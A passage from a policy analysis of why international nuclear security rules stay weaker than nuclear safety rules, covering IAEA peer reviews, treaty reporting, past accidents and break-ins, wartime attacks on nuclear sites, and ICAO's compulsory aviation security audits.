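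Some missions have gone to working plants. An IPPAS team visited the Mihama power plant in Japan in July 2024, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) includes a photograph of the visit. Japan was evidently willing to let foreigners examine the plant's protection and to let the public know which plant it was.

Governments also seem to care who the reviewers are. A Chinese expert was on the team that visited Pakistan, and Pakistani experts took part in an IPPAS mission to China, a close partner, in the same year, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors*. It is harder to imagine Pakistan letting an Indian expert examine the guards at Karachi. So secrecy may well limit the choice of reviewers, although Pakistan also accepted experts from two NATO members.

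### What the public and other governments learn

The IAEA announces IPPAS missions in press releases, "subject to confidentiality requirements" agreed with the host. The full report belongs to the host, and outsiders usually learn only the dates, the host's name, some of the places visited and a general verdict, which is nearly always favorable.

A few governments have published more. Canada released the report on its 2015 IPPAS mission with sensitive passages removed, which suggests that these reports can be published in part without creating a danger. A government can remove the guard numbers and publish the findings on laws, training and supervision, just as safety regulators remove commercial secrets from what they publish. However, readers of an edited report cannot tell whether the government removed passages to protect security or to avoid political embarrassment.

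The IAEA also shares findings through a database of more than 500 good practices from IPPAS missions, which is open to officials in member states and does not name the countries reviewed. Most of the entries concern protection systems at particular sites, the subject on which governments have most to hide, but removing the names was apparently enough to make them willing to share. Because the database holds only good practices, governments cannot use it to learn which faults reviewers keep finding or how other countries repaired them.

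Governments also admit weaknesses to the IAEA in private when they draw up a security plan with it, which lists what the country needs and who could help. In return, they get training and equipment, and no other government gets to question them. By the end of 2024, 93 governments had approved a plan with the agency, and another 17 plans were waiting for approval. Governments ranked physical protection as their greatest need, especially for radioactive material and transport.

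Governments could also publish some facts about every site at almost no risk. The Stanley Foundation's *Preventing Weak Links in Nuclear Security* (2014), a summary of another workshop of the Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, gives the example of exercises in which a mock attack force tries to defeat the guards. An operator could announce that it had held one without giving the time, place or details. For countries and companies that would share information only with their peers, the group recommended guarantees of confidentiality.

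Some of the secrecy is probably habit. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* is marked "For official use only", yet anyone can download it from the agency's website. At the 2022 review conference, governments described how they were carrying out the amended treaty, but their statements are not public. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website of Hiroshima Prefecture, could report on the implementation described there only for China and the United States. For the other countries, it had to use their public statements on nuclear security to the IAEA's General Conference.

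### Operators who review each other in private

Nuclear safety is also less open than it is reputed to be. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) conducts the most regular reviews of power plants but does not publish them. A team of experienced staff from other companies spends a few weeks at a plant, watches people work, interviews them and compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere. It gives its findings to the plant's managers and the head of the company.

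Companies accept peer review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) because an accident at any plant can close their own. In 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. WANO gives a well-run company a way to press the others to improve.

Decker and Rauhut describe WANO's reviews as similar to those of its American forerunner, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but less compelling. A good INPO rating brings an American operator benefits such as lower insurance premiums, while WANO relies more on the opinion of other managers. After Fukushima, WANO's members increased the number of reviews they must accept, and each plant now has one at least every four years.

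WANO keeps its reports confidential so that people will speak freely. A shift supervisor is more likely to tell other engineers that his crew skips a check than to tell a newspaper, a competitor or the regulator, which might shut the plant. Confidentiality also means the reviewers can be blunter. IAEA teams write for governments and ultimately the public, so they word their reports more cautiously.

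Because WANO's reviews are confidential, outsiders have to trust the process. A neighbouring government cannot learn from WANO whether the plant across the border did badly, or whether a poor review led to any repairs. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi belonged to WANO long before the accident, so membership and confidential review were not enough to make a plant safe.

WANO requires its members to accept reviews but keeps the reports confidential. Secrecy is therefore compatible with compulsory review, and governments could have agreed to regular IPPAS missions without publishing the reports. Secrecy alone cannot explain why they did not.

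A reasonable objection to this is that WANO's members all want the same thing and are unlikely to attack each other's plants, whereas some governments might pass what they learned to a hostile group or use it in a war. A host can reduce the danger by rejecting particular experts, but if every country did so, countries might be reviewed only by their friends. Those reviews could still find faults, but they would do less to reassure anyone else.

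The operators could have extended their safety reviews to security, since they already had the reviewers, the schedule and the trust. According to the Stanley Foundation, INPO and WANO "have not been eager" to do so. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, which was modelled on WANO, took up training instead of peer review. By 2016 more than 500 people had registered for its professional programme. Training makes individual managers more competent, but it does not show whether their sites are well protected.

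### Laws that governments did not send

Article 14 of the amended Physical Protection Convention requires each party to tell the IAEA which laws and regulations implement the convention. The agency keeps the submissions on an information portal. A list of laws would not help an attacker, so the number of governments that have not sent one shows how often something other than secrecy holds them back.

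| Date | States that had sent their laws | Parties to the Amendment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 43 | 123 | 35% |
| 2023 | 73 | 131 | 56% |
| End of 2024 | 84 | 137 | At most 61% |

The middle row comes from NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023) and the others from the IAEA. The 2024 share is a maximum because the IAEA's total of 84 covers the original convention as well as the Amendment. The share would be about half if measured against all 165 parties to the convention.

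Submissions of national laws rose fastest around the 2022 review conference. Officials preparing for it had broadly agreed that every party should send its laws before the conference opened, if possible. In 2024, only six countries sent theirs for the first time. That September the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, reminded parties to send their laws "without further delay", the IAEA reported.

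Most countries publish their laws anyway. Some governments classify detailed regulations, but the treaty's exemption for secrets lets them send the law and withhold the regulations.

Article 5 of the treaty also requires each party to name a contact for physical protection. By the end of 2024, 138 states had done so, while 84 had sent their laws. Neither duty reveals anything useful to a thief, so work and embarrassment fit these figures better than fear of attackers does. Naming an office takes one letter, but sending the laws means finding them, perhaps translating them, and getting several ministries to agree on the list. Some governments may also have no adequate law to send and be reluctant to admit it.

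The totals do not show which explanation applies to which country. Indifference is the likely cause if most of the missing countries have no nuclear sites. If many of them hold weapons-usable material, secrecy, or at least a general reluctance to tell outsiders about security, would be harder to dismiss.

A national report on nuclear safety is far more work than a list of laws, yet 85 of the 98 parties to the CNS, or 87 per cent, submitted one for the 2026 review meeting. Countries with nuclear power plants have more reason to take part, and they make up a larger share of the parties to the CNS than of the parties to the security treaty. But the CNS also sets a deadline, other governments read the reports, and a government that hasn't submitted one has to explain why at the review meeting. Nobody assesses the submissions on security, so a government loses nothing by sending them late or never.

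### The pledge of 2014

At the third Nuclear Security Summit, held in The Hague in March 2014, 35 governments signed a joint statement on putting the IAEA's security guidance into practice. The statement was drafted by the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which had hosted the three summits. The IAEA circulated the text to all its members that October as INFCIRC/869, so that countries outside the summits could subscribe.

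The signatories promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations, including INFCIRC/225, through their own laws and practice. They also promised to assess their own security, to invite peer reviews from time to time and act on the findings, and to ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security were "demonstrably competent".

The Amendment's negotiators had in 2001 ruled out binding versions of the pledge's central promises. Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had called a revision of the treaty inopportune in 1999, all signed the pledge. They were by then willing to say publicly that they would follow the recommendations and admit reviewers, as long as the promise was political and they decided when to keep it. If secrecy had been their main objection to review, it should have stopped them from making this promise too. They had avoided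 a legal duty, and perhaps having to answer for it.

Russia and Pakistan did not subscribe. China and India also stayed out at first, but they and Jordan subscribed later, bringing the total to 38. Governments can invite reviewers without subscribing, as Pakistan did for a mission in 2026.

Subscribers to the pledge do not have to report on what they have done, and they hold no regular meeting to compare results. Outsiders can look for the IAEA's press releases on IPPAS missions, but they cannot check whether a government acted on the reviewers' findings.

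The IAEA would also struggle to carry out the reviews. If every IPPAS mission went to one of the 38 subscribers, the 2024 pace of six missions a year would give each country a review about every six years. At the slower pace since then, each would wait more than sixteen years. A commitment to periodic review would have needed more money and reviewers, and the pledge provided neither.

### The Nuclear Security Index

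Since governments do not report on each other's nuclear security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative assesses it from outside. Its Nuclear Security Index, first published in 2012, scores countries from 0 to 100 on questions about their laws, regulators, treaty commitments and political conditions. The researchers rely on public information and invite governments to comment on the data about them.

The 2023 edition contains three rankings. The first covers how the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material protect it, the second covers how countries with less or none support international efforts, and the third covers protection against sabotage in 46 countries and Taiwan. Australia came first for securing weapons-usable material, as it had in every earlier edition.

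Algeria and Brazil had set up independent regulators since 2020, but eight of the 47 countries and areas with nuclear facilities still had none for their civil sites, and three of those eight held weapons-usable material. The Amendment requires its parties to separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy, so lacking an independent regulator is a more serious failing than not sending in a list of laws. Scores for carrying out Security Council Resolution 1540 fell in 11 countries, and the average declined for the first time.

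The index is useful for recording facts such as whether a country has ratified a treaty or requires operators to test their guards. It cannot measure the number or quality of those guards, and it does not rate the security of military stocks. Two countries with the same regulations get the same marks on questions about regulation even if one never enforces them. The method also favours openness, since the researchers can credit only what they can find. A low score may therefore reflect weak protection or a government that publishes little.

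NTI writes that the 58 parties that had not sent their laws under Article 14 had "not yet demonstrated" that they were implementing the treaty. But sending a law shows only that the law exists, and a country may have good or poor guards whether or not it has sent a good law.

Governments themselves have little better information. The IAEA's yearly review of nuclear security mostly counts missions, plans, courses and publications. In its March 2026 statement, the European Union asked for a "more analytical perspective" on trends in nuclear security. The 2025 review reports that participants rated the agency's security courses 4.74 out of 5 on average, but it does not report how many of the weaknesses found by IPPAS teams their hosts have since fixed.

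## What followed accidents, thefts and attacks

If governments tighten international rules after one country's failure harms others, the nuclear accidents and attacks of the past half-century that did visible damage abroad should have led to strong rules, and the rest to weak rules or none. The reactor accidents fit this pattern fairly well. The security events are harder to interpret, because the only one that clearly changed international law, the attacks of September 2001, involved no nuclear material.

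| Event | Effect on other countries | What governments agreed internationally | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Alarm, almost no radioactivity | Voluntary guidelines on warning and help | 5 to 6 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe | Two conventions, on warning and on help; later the CNS | 5 months; 8 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Worldwide alarm, traces of radioactivity | An IAEA action plan and the Vienna Declaration, neither binding | 6 months; 4 years |
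| Smuggling seizures, 1990s | Stolen uranium and plutonium crossed borders; no attack followed | Assistance and advice, no new duty | – |
| September 2001 | Worldwide fear of terrorism | Resolution 1540, the nuclear terrorism convention, the 2005 Amendment | Under 3 years; under 4 years for the other two |
| Pelindaba 2007, Y-12 2012, Doel 2014 | Alarm, mostly among specialists | Nothing | – |
| Zaporizhzhia, since 2022 | Alarm across Europe, no major release | No new treaty | – |
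| Strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Alarm, and inspectors lost track of enriched uranium | No new treaty | – |

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The thick concrete building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactivity. On average, people living nearby received a smaller dose than a chest X-ray gives, but well over 100,000 of them left home for several days.

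The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling before they noticed their mistake. The crew in Pennsylvania never heard about it. American companies had therefore set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by December 1979 to pool what they knew. The federal regulator demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans.

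Governments signed no treaty. In 1984 and 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on how states might warn their neighbours of accidents and how others might send help. The accident had hurt nobody abroad, so this is roughly the response the spillover explanation predicts.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor had no such building around it. When it exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactivity spread over much of Europe, and the Soviet government kept quiet. Workers at a Swedish power plant more than a thousand kilometres away found contamination on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Dover and Pomper describe the outrage of people who learned of their exposure only afterwards. Several governments restricted the sale of milk and vegetables, and Britain kept some controls on sheep from upland farms until 2012.

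Governments adopted the two conventions, on early notification and on assistance, exactly five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Experts drafted them in about four weeks that summer, working quickly because the IAEA's guidelines of 1984 and 1985 already covered the same subjects and governments mainly had to turn advice into law. The conventions also required little of states, which could promise to notify their neighbours of an accident without changing anything at their reactors.

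A treaty on reactor safety itself took eight years after Chernobyl. Governments at first preferred to keep the IAEA's safety standards voluntary, and they agreed only in 1991 to prepare a convention. By then the Soviet Union was falling apart. Western governments had begun to look closely at Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe, some of them in new states with little money and inexperienced regulators, and in 1992 the leading industrial countries offered to help pay for improvements. Diplomats finished the CNS in June 1994. Chernobyl was the obvious cause of the 1986 conventions, but the CNS resulted from both the accident and the Soviet collapse.

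The response to Chernobyl also suggests that a habit of secrecy alone does not explain why security stayed weaker than safety. Dover and Pomper write that before the accident, states were reluctant to cooperate even on nuclear safety because they usually treated nuclear matters as secret. Governments relaxed that secrecy when they had a strong enough reason, and in August 1986 the Soviet government itself sent experts to Vienna to explain in detail what had gone wrong. Governments might still find it harder to relax secrecy about guards, since an account of a reactor's design faults helps an attacker much less than details of how a site is guarded.

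Radioactivity also forced Moscow to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident, because Swedish instruments would have detected the cloud whatever the Soviet government announced. No comparable evidence would reveal that a government had lost a few kilograms of plutonium.

### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 drove more than 150,000 people from their homes. Other countries measured only traces of radioactivity, but the accident caused alarm worldwide.

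Critics called the IAEA's response to the Fukushima accident slow and confusing. The agency depended on limited and inconsistent information from Japan. Its Director General, Yukiya Amano, called ministers together in June 2011 and presented an action plan to the Board of Governors in September. According to Dover and Pomper, member states blocked an expansion of the agency's safety responsibilities at the same Board meeting. The European Union went further than the rest of the world. Its members put their plants through "stress tests", which examined how each would cope with extreme events, and a multinational panel reviewed the results. Elsewhere the main new text was the non-binding Vienna Declaration of 2015.

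Before the Fukushima accident, Japan had reported to every review meeting of the CNS. The treaty calls for an effective separation between regulating and promoting nuclear power, but Japan's regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted it. In 2007, an IAEA team advised the government to clarify how the regulator shared its work with a second safety body. The agency's 2015 study of the accident found that Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice on severe accidents and on reassessing natural hazards. Japan created an independent regulator in 2012, after the meltdowns.

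This case matters to anyone who wants to copy the safety regime for security, because Japan left the weak point in place even though other governments had the right to ask about it and a regular occasion to do so.

The Fukushima accident caused great alarm but led to little new law. This fits the spillover explanation, because the damage stayed mostly in Japan. Another possible explanation is expense, since governments already had a treaty by 2011 and the next step would have been binding technical standards, which cost money. Both explanations predict little new law, so this case can't distinguish between them.

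### Stolen uranium in the 1990s

George Bunn and Steinhausler write in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves* that the IAEA had recorded 139 reports of illicit trafficking in nuclear material by September 1999. Most came from Europe, perhaps only because European police were better at finding smuggled material. Some cases were serious. Police in Prague seized several kilograms of highly enriched Russian uranium from a gang with members in four countries. In 1998, police in Italy and Belgium recovered uranium stolen from a research reactor in the Congo. Officials in Colombia seized 600 grams in 2001 but did not find out where it had come from.

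The thefts exposed very poor protection. A survey for the Russian regulator found that insiders took part in every known theft between 1990 and 1995 from sites the regulator supervised, and that the sites' protection and accounting systems detected none of them.

One state's failure had visibly crossed borders, and governments responded with help and advice. The United States paid for fences, locks and detectors at Russian sites, the IAEA began its IPPAS missions in 1995, and experts revised INFCIRC/225 in 1999. Other governments rejected a US proposal for binding standards and reports.

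George Bunn and Steinhausler offered some guesses about why. Nuclear companies may not have wanted the expense, and China and Russia may have feared inspections. Some European governments that had already helped pay for better protection in Russia may not have believed that uranium stolen in the Congo or Colombia could threaten them. The guess about Europe matters most for the spillover explanation, because it would mean that governments knew about the thefts and still did not expect to be harmed.

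According to the same account, experts from developing countries told the IAEA's working group that they had trouble getting their parliaments to pass laws on physical protection and fund it because there was no international requirement. A binding rule would have helped these officials at home, which complicates the idea that poorer countries did not want a stronger treaty.

### September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 did not hit a nuclear site, but they changed what officials thought attackers might do. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called them "a wake-up call to us all". On 19 September, the agency acknowledged that most nuclear power plants could not withstand the impact of a large airliner full of fuel without releasing radioactivity.

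National governments tightened nuclear security within weeks. American plants went on their highest alert, France placed anti-aircraft missiles at its La Hague reprocessing plant, and Japan put armed guards at nuclear sites for the first time. In November 2001, IAEA staff proposed a programme against nuclear terrorism costing $30 million to $50 million a year.

International law took longer to change, and each of the three new instruments also had other causes. The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The nuclear terrorism convention of April 2005 began as a Russian draft in the 1990s, but talks on it had stalled. The parties to the Physical Protection Convention adopted the Amendment in July 2005, but experts had recommended an amendment four months before the attacks.

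Governments produced the Amendment less than four years after September 2001, half the time they had taken to produce the CNS after Chernobyl. The two agreements differed in content. The experts had ruled out regular reports and peer review for the Amendment in May 2001. Writing later that year, George Bunn and Steinhausler hoped that the new fear of terrorism would lead the drafters to add verification or reporting, or at least a duty to send the IAEA each country's laws on physical protection. The Amendment included only the last of these, extending a duty already in the treaty to cover more laws.

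The ban on review survived the attacks of September 2001, after which hardly any government could call terrorism remote. This counts against one version of the spillover argument, in which governments refuse review because they underestimate dangers they have not experienced. However, the attacks were an imperfect test, because no country had been hurt by another's careless guarding of nuclear material. Governments had reason to strengthen their own defences and prosecute terrorists, but no particular reason to question each other about plutonium stores.

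### Three break-ins

Early on 8 November 2007, four armed men got through the electrified fence at Pelindaba, a South African site that stored enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. They reached an emergency control room and shot a staff member, who survived. A second group exchanged fire with a guard elsewhere on the site. Both groups escaped without reaching the uranium, and nobody has established what they wanted. The operator suspended several security staff, and an IAEA team visited at South Africa's invitation.

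On 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, the main American store of weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall of the storage building and waited for someone to come. The guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. The government replaced the security contractor, and Congress held hearings.

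On 5 August 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine, which overheated and was badly damaged. The reactor shut down safely and stayed shut for more than four months. The saboteur was almost certainly an insider, but the police never proved who it was. Belgium tightened its supervision of people working in sensitive areas.

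All three events changed only national rules and practice, and no government used them to reopen the treaty. Doel comes closest to a test of spillover, because the plant is a few kilometres from the Dutch border. But the saboteur damaged the part of the plant that makes electricity and no radioactivity escaped, so the Dutch suffered no harm to complain about. An attack on the cooling system would have been a far better test, because it could have released radioactivity.

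The Y-12 break-in happened in a military programme, which the Physical Protection Convention does not cover.

### What security specialists said had changed their countries' rules

Most of the response to a security incident takes place inside governments, where outsiders rarely see it. To learn about it, Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell (2014) surveyed specialists for *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*. They approached specialists in all 26 countries that had nuclear weapons or enough weapons-usable material to need the highest level of protection, and received answers from 16 of those countries. Specialists in Norway and Australia, which had smaller amounts, also answered. The 21 respondents were three Russians, two Americans and one person from each of the other countries. Most managed security at a site or worked for a regulator. They answered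 during 2012, on a promise of anonymity.

The questions covered which attackers the specialists thought credible, how their country set its design basis threat, what had changed over the previous 15 years, and what had caused or held back the changes. All but four of the specialists said the rules had become "much more stringent", and the other four said they had become modestly more so. They then rated each cause of change from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (the dominant cause). The averages give every country equal weight.

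| Cause of change | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Incidents in other countries | 3.4 |
| Incidents in their own country | 2.4 |
| Security reviews and assessments | 2.4 |
| IAEA recommendations | 2.4 |
| Other events that changed views of the threat | 1.9 |
| International legal obligations | 1.9 |
| Cooperation with or help from other states | 1.6 |
| Pressure from parliament, press or public | 1.6 |
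| Individual policymakers' own decisions | 1.5 |
| Recommendations from other states | 1.4 |
| Demands from a nuclear supplier | 1.4 |

The foreign incident people had in mind was usually the September 2001 attacks. The Indian specialist was an exception, explaining that India had faced sophisticated terrorist attacks before then. The specialists from France, Germany, Japan and Kazakhstan said that incidents at home had played no part.

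This is weaker evidence than it first appears that governments act on shocks from abroad. The shock was a terrorist attack on office buildings, and governments responded by guarding their own nuclear sites better, which required no treaty. They were learning from another country's misfortune, not suffering the effects of its negligence.

International legal obligations came in the middle of the list, below the IAEA's recommendations, which are not binding. Bunn and Harrell think this is because the treaties are so vague that few countries had to change anything to comply. The Amendment was also not yet in force in 2012. The gap between 2.4 and 1.9 is small for a sample this size, however, and specialists from France, China, the Czech Republic and Kazakhstan rated legal obligations as a dominant cause.

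The specialists put operators' worries about cost first among the obstacles to change, with a mean of 2.0. Complicated decision-making came next at 1.7, then the belief that existing arrangements were good enough at 1.4. Neither secrecy nor sovereignty was among the options. Respondents could name other obstacles, and two did. The Australian mentioned the regulator's limited resources, and the Belgian mentioned public unease about giving guns to private guards. (Belgium sent soldiers to guard its nuclear plants in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in Paris. The earlier sabotage at Doel had not prompted it to do so.) The absence of secrecy and sovereignty from the answers proves little, because neither would stop a government from improving its own guards, though both matter when outsiders want to examine its security.

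The specialists could refuse any question as too sensitive, but they rarely did, which surprised Bunn and Harrell. No more than three refused even to compare their country's design basis threat with the published American one. Matthew Bunn blamed sovereignty for the weak international rules. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Our nuclear insecurity* (2014) that security, unlike the IAEA's verification work, "is considered a sovereign matter for each country".

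Countries that had made progress were probably more likely to answer, and Israel, North Korea, South Africa and Belarus are missing. Some answers also look too optimistic. At least two specialists called their country's design basis threat comparable to the American one, but their countries allow no armed guards at nuclear sites and rely on police arriving from outside. In American exercises, mock attackers often reach their target within minutes.

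### War at nuclear sites

Armed forces carried out the worst recent attacks on nuclear sites, but the Amendment excludes what armed forces do in an armed conflict. This is because the Amendment requires each party to treat sabotage of a nuclear site as a crime and to prosecute or extradite the suspect. Without the exclusion, a pilot who bombed a reactor on orders could face arrest in any member state, and governments with large armed forces would probably not have joined. The laws of war already covered such attacks, and treaties against terrorism commonly leave soldiers' conduct to those laws.

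The laws of war also have gaps. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if the attack could release radioactivity and cause severe civilian losses. But it allows exceptions and does not mention enrichment plants. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it, though more general rules, such as the ban on attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, still bind them.

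Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Its six reactors no longer generate power but still need electricity for cooling, and each side routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). On 25 November 2026, the plant lost its only remaining outside power line and had to depend on diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported that the plant had enough generator fuel for more than ten days.

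The IAEA has done more in Ukraine than either treaty requires of anyone. It has kept experts at the country's nuclear plants since 2022, and by September 2024 its staff were also monitoring the electrical substations that feed the plants (IAEA, 2024). In *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*, Kitsell (2025) told the IAEA's Board on behalf of the UK that a strike on one substation in October 2025 had cut off power for three hours to the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor. In November 2026 the IAEA was trying to arrange its ninth local ceasefire so that engineers could repair a line at Zaporizhzhia.

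All this depends on the consent of Ukraine and Russia. The agency cannot order either side to stop firing, and it declines to say who fired. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has explained that the agency consists of observers who can speak only about what they can verify independently, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online (2026), relaying the Russian news agency Interfax. This restraint keeps the agency's experts welcome at the plant, but if radioactivity crossed a border, the people best placed to trace the cause might not say who was responsible.

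Iran shows how little the IAEA can do without consent. On 12 June 2025, its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety. Israel and the United States began a second war on 28 February 2026, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026), and nuclear sites came under attack again. When that war began, the agency staffed its emergency centre, put a regional network of radiation monitors on alert and at first found no rise in radiation, the IAEA (2026) reported.

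Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025. But Murphy (2026) reported in November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Iran had not let them into the bombed sites since the first strikes. The agency watches those sites by satellite, so it cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than fifty times the threshold for the IAEA's highest category of protection. In March 2026, the agency estimated that a little over 200 kilograms of the stock was still at Isfahan. No outsider has a treaty right to ask whether the stock is properly guarded, which is a matter of nuclear security in the strict sense. Iran has not joined the Physical Protection Convention, and safeguards inspectors would not check the guards even if they could get in.

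The fighting has also endangered a country that was not the target of either war. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, and that the plant then needed its diesel generators.

None of this has produced a new treaty. Iran's state broadcaster reported that the country called in September 2026 for a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities (Press TV, *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA*, 2026). Four months earlier, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a closing document. Among other disputes, the United States insisted on wording against Iran's nuclear ambitions, and Iran complained that a passage condemning the strikes had disappeared from the draft, according to the Arms Control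 Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Their previous conference had failed in 2022 after Russia objected to references to Zaporizhzhia.

These conferences work by consensus, so a state can block criticism of its own attack. In 1986, by contrast, the Soviet government helped write the rules prompted by its own accident at Chernobyl. Even when other countries can see the harm and trace it to a state, they may not get a rule if that state doesn't want one.

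### How much weight the cases can bear

There are very few cases to judge from. Only one accident, Chernobyl, seriously contaminated many countries. A 1957 fire in a British military reactor at Windscale also sent radioactivity over parts of continental Europe, though far less. Britain then set up a nuclear inspectorate, but governments made no international rules on warning or safety. Governments may make such rules only after an accident does a lot of harm abroad, or people in 1957 may just have known and worried less about fallout from reactors.

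The end of the Cold War further complicates the comparison. It opened eastern European reactors to Western scrutiny and made governments there eager for help, just as diplomats were drafting the CNS. It also left uranium and plutonium badly guarded, which gave governments a reason to strengthen security too. They responded with assistance rather than a treaty on reporting, which suggests that the end of the Cold War was not enough by itself to produce one. It may still have been necessary for the CNS. The 1986 conventions are clearer evidence because governments adopted them during the Cold War, but they deal with what a state must do after an accident.

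The most important prediction about security is untested, because nobody has set off a nuclear explosion with stolen material and no saboteur has spread radioactivity over a neighbouring country. Governments might respond to either event with compulsory review within months, or with closed borders, military strikes and more secrecy. The response to the September 2001 attacks gives some reason to expect the latter, at least at first.

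Some relevant events are probably also missing from the record. Bunn and Harrell point out that nuclear operators analyse the causes of safety incidents and share the lessons with each other, but have no comparable system for security. They proposed an international database of thefts, attempted thefts and failures of protection, which would omit weaknesses until the site had fixed them. Without one, governments can't respond to incidents they never hear about, and researchers will undercount security failures.

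## Binding inspection in other secretive fields

Airports, seaports, chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants all have secrets that governments want to keep. Governments have still accepted binding international rules for all four, and international inspectors check compliance in three of them. Sovereignty and secrecy therefore do not on their own rule out binding standards or compulsory inspection.

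| | Aviation security | Port and ship security | Chemical weapons | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is binding | Standards for airports and airlines | Security plans for ports and ships | A ban on the weapons; declaration of stocks and certain plants | Declaration of all nuclear material, for states without nuclear weapons |
| Who inspects | International teams; some trading partners | Each government; some trading partners | International inspectors | International inspectors |
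| How secrets stay protected | Only the audited state gets the full report | Foreign officers may not normally read a ship's plan | Managed access | Managed access; limits on what inspectors may pass on |
| What the public learns | World averages | Little, apart from American lists of weak ports | Totals; few details of any plant | A yearly conclusion for each country |
| What moved governments | September 2001 | September 2001 | Iraq's chemical attacks; the end of the Cold War | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; Iraq's hidden weapons programme |

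### Aviation: compulsory audits with confidential reports

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets rules for air travel under the 1944 Chicago Convention. ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) sets standards for protecting air travel against hijackings, bombs and other attacks, and is the twelfth edition since 1975. States must meet these standards or tell ICAO where their practice differs. The standards cover the screening of passengers, baggage and cargo, access to restricted areas, and the response to an attack. As at a nuclear plant, this work involves police and intelligence services as well as the operator.

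For more than 25 years, ICAO did not audit whether states met these standards. Its members asked it to consider doing so in October 2001, weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Ministers endorsed regular, mandatory audits of all member states the following February, and the first took place that November, according to ICAO's *The Creation of the USAP*. The same attacks did not persuade governments to add peer review to the Physical Protection Convention. Because the attackers had used airliners and not nuclear material, this supports the view that governments respond to harm they have experienced.

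The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) officially notifies a state of an audit four to six months ahead. It asks governments to supply its auditors, who come from a pool of 143 certified experts. ICAO (2025) counted 84 audits between 2022 and 2024, 13 of them based on documents alone. The audited countries included China, India and the United States. Pakistan was also audited, although it had stressed sovereign rights when it joined the nuclear security Amendment.

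ICAO gives the audit report only to the audited state. In 2007 its members asked it to consider sharing limited information about the results. Each government can now see two charts for every audited country on a secure website, one showing how well the country supervises aviation security and the other how far it complies with Annex 17.

ICAO has a faster procedure for a serious failing, such as letting flights continue without effective baggage screening. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that the state receives the detailed finding within 15 days of the closing meeting and then has at most 15 days to act. If the state does not fix the problem, ICAO tells all member governments that it has an unresolved concern, but not what the concern is.

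Between 2022 and 2024, states fixed 17 provisional concerns before ICAO disclosed them to other governments. Over the same period, ICAO confirmed ten concerns, and four were resolved. The prospect of disclosure probably helped, though some faults may have been easy to fix. At the end of 2024, 24 concerns in 11 countries were still unresolved.

ICAO did not publicly name those 11 countries. In the same paper, it named six countries with unresolved safety concerns, including Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. ICAO says it treats the two differently because publishing security gaps could help attackers. Secrecy therefore limits what the public learns about aviation security, but every member state must still accept both safety and security audits. If secrecy were the only obstacle in the nuclear field, one would expect a similar arrangement there.

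The audits have not made airports uniformly secure. Average compliance with Annex 17 was about 71 per cent, and 73 per cent of audited states had national rules that did not accurately reflect all its standards or gave too little guidance. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the security audits. ICAO says the programmes increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. This dependence, which is also a problem for the IAEA's security work, can slow a compulsory audit system but need not prevent one.

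### Refusing flights

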